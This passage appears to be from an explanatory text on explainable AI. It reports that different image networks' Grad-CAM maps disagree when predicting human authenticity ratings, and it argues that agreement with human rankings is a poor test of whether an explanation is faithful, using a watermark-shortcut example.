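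The best networks' predictions correlated with the human ratings at about 0.63. Because people's ratings are noisy, the researchers estimated that no model could exceed 0.82, so the best networks reached about 80% of the maximum.

But people also tended to rate high-quality images as authentic (the two ratings had a correlation of 0.84), so a network could predict authenticity by detecting blur and other flaws. To check for this, the researchers removed the linear effect of quality from both the authenticity ratings and the predictions, then measured the remaining correlation. The last column of the table shows how similar the Grad-CAM maps were across ten training runs of the added part.

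| Network | Correlation with authenticity | Correlation with quality | Authenticity, quality removed | Similarity of heat maps across runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.78 |
| ResNet152 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.99 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| VGG-19 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.03 | 0.99 |
| VGG-16 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

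VGG-16 predicted authenticity slightly better than EfficientNetB3, but almost entirely through quality. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.61 with quality, which in turn had a correlation of 0.84 with authenticity. These two correlations alone would produce a correlation of about 0.61 × 0.84 = 0.51 between its predictions and authenticity, close to the actual 0.54. VGG-16's heat maps were also extremely consistent across runs, so consistency doesn't guarantee that an explanation describes the right evidence.

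Different networks generally gave different explanations for the same image. Agreement between their Grad-CAM maps was low to moderate on average. For maps made by covering patches of the image, it was close to zero, except between the two VGG networks (0.35). Some of this disagreement may come from the heat maps. The maps made by covering patches are noisy, and the researchers did not formally check the heat-map methods on these networks. The high consistency within each network is partly expected, since only the small added part changed between runs.

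Averaging the predictions of 60 trained models, ten for each network, raised the correlation with human ratings to 0.73. Re Depaolini and Hasson take this as a sign that the networks use different evidence, which an average can combine. They conclude that even when a model predicts people's judgements well, its explanations are only weak evidence about how people make them.

The same problem affects rankings. Two networks could order X-rays almost exactly as a radiologist does, even if one ranks them by the amount of fluid around the lungs and the other by a feature that usually accompanies the fluid, such as the patient's position. Their nDCG would be equally high, so nobody could tell from it which network used the fluid.

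### When a ranking should disagree with people

High agreement with human rankings can even be a sign of failure. Suppose a network recognises the horse in a query image only by the image's watermark, and the reference images are those in the table below. People who rank these images by content put the horse in the same pose first.

| Image | Place in the human order | Watermark |
|---|---|---|
| A: horse in the same pose | 1 | No |
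| B: horse in another pose | 2 | No |
| C: distant horse in snow | 3 | Yes |
| D: sports car | 4 | Yes |

A faithful ranking puts the two watermarked images first, for example in the order C, D, A, B. With the relevances from the earlier four-image calculation, this order has an nDCG of 0.77, not much better than the 0.72 for the reversed order. A ranking that ignored the network and compared only the visible content would score 1.00, even though it would hide the shortcut.

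The identical subclass test has the same weakness. A human ranking is a fair reference for a tool meant to find what a doctor would want to see, as in the X-ray study, but it is a fair test of faithfulness only if the network is already known to use the same features as people.

Disagreement with people does not prove that a ranking is faithful, since a random order would disagree too. To tell a faithful ranking from a random one, researchers could rank the same images before and after training the network to ignore the watermark. A faithful ranking should move from C, D, A, B towards the human order, while a ranking based only on visible content would score 1.00 both times.
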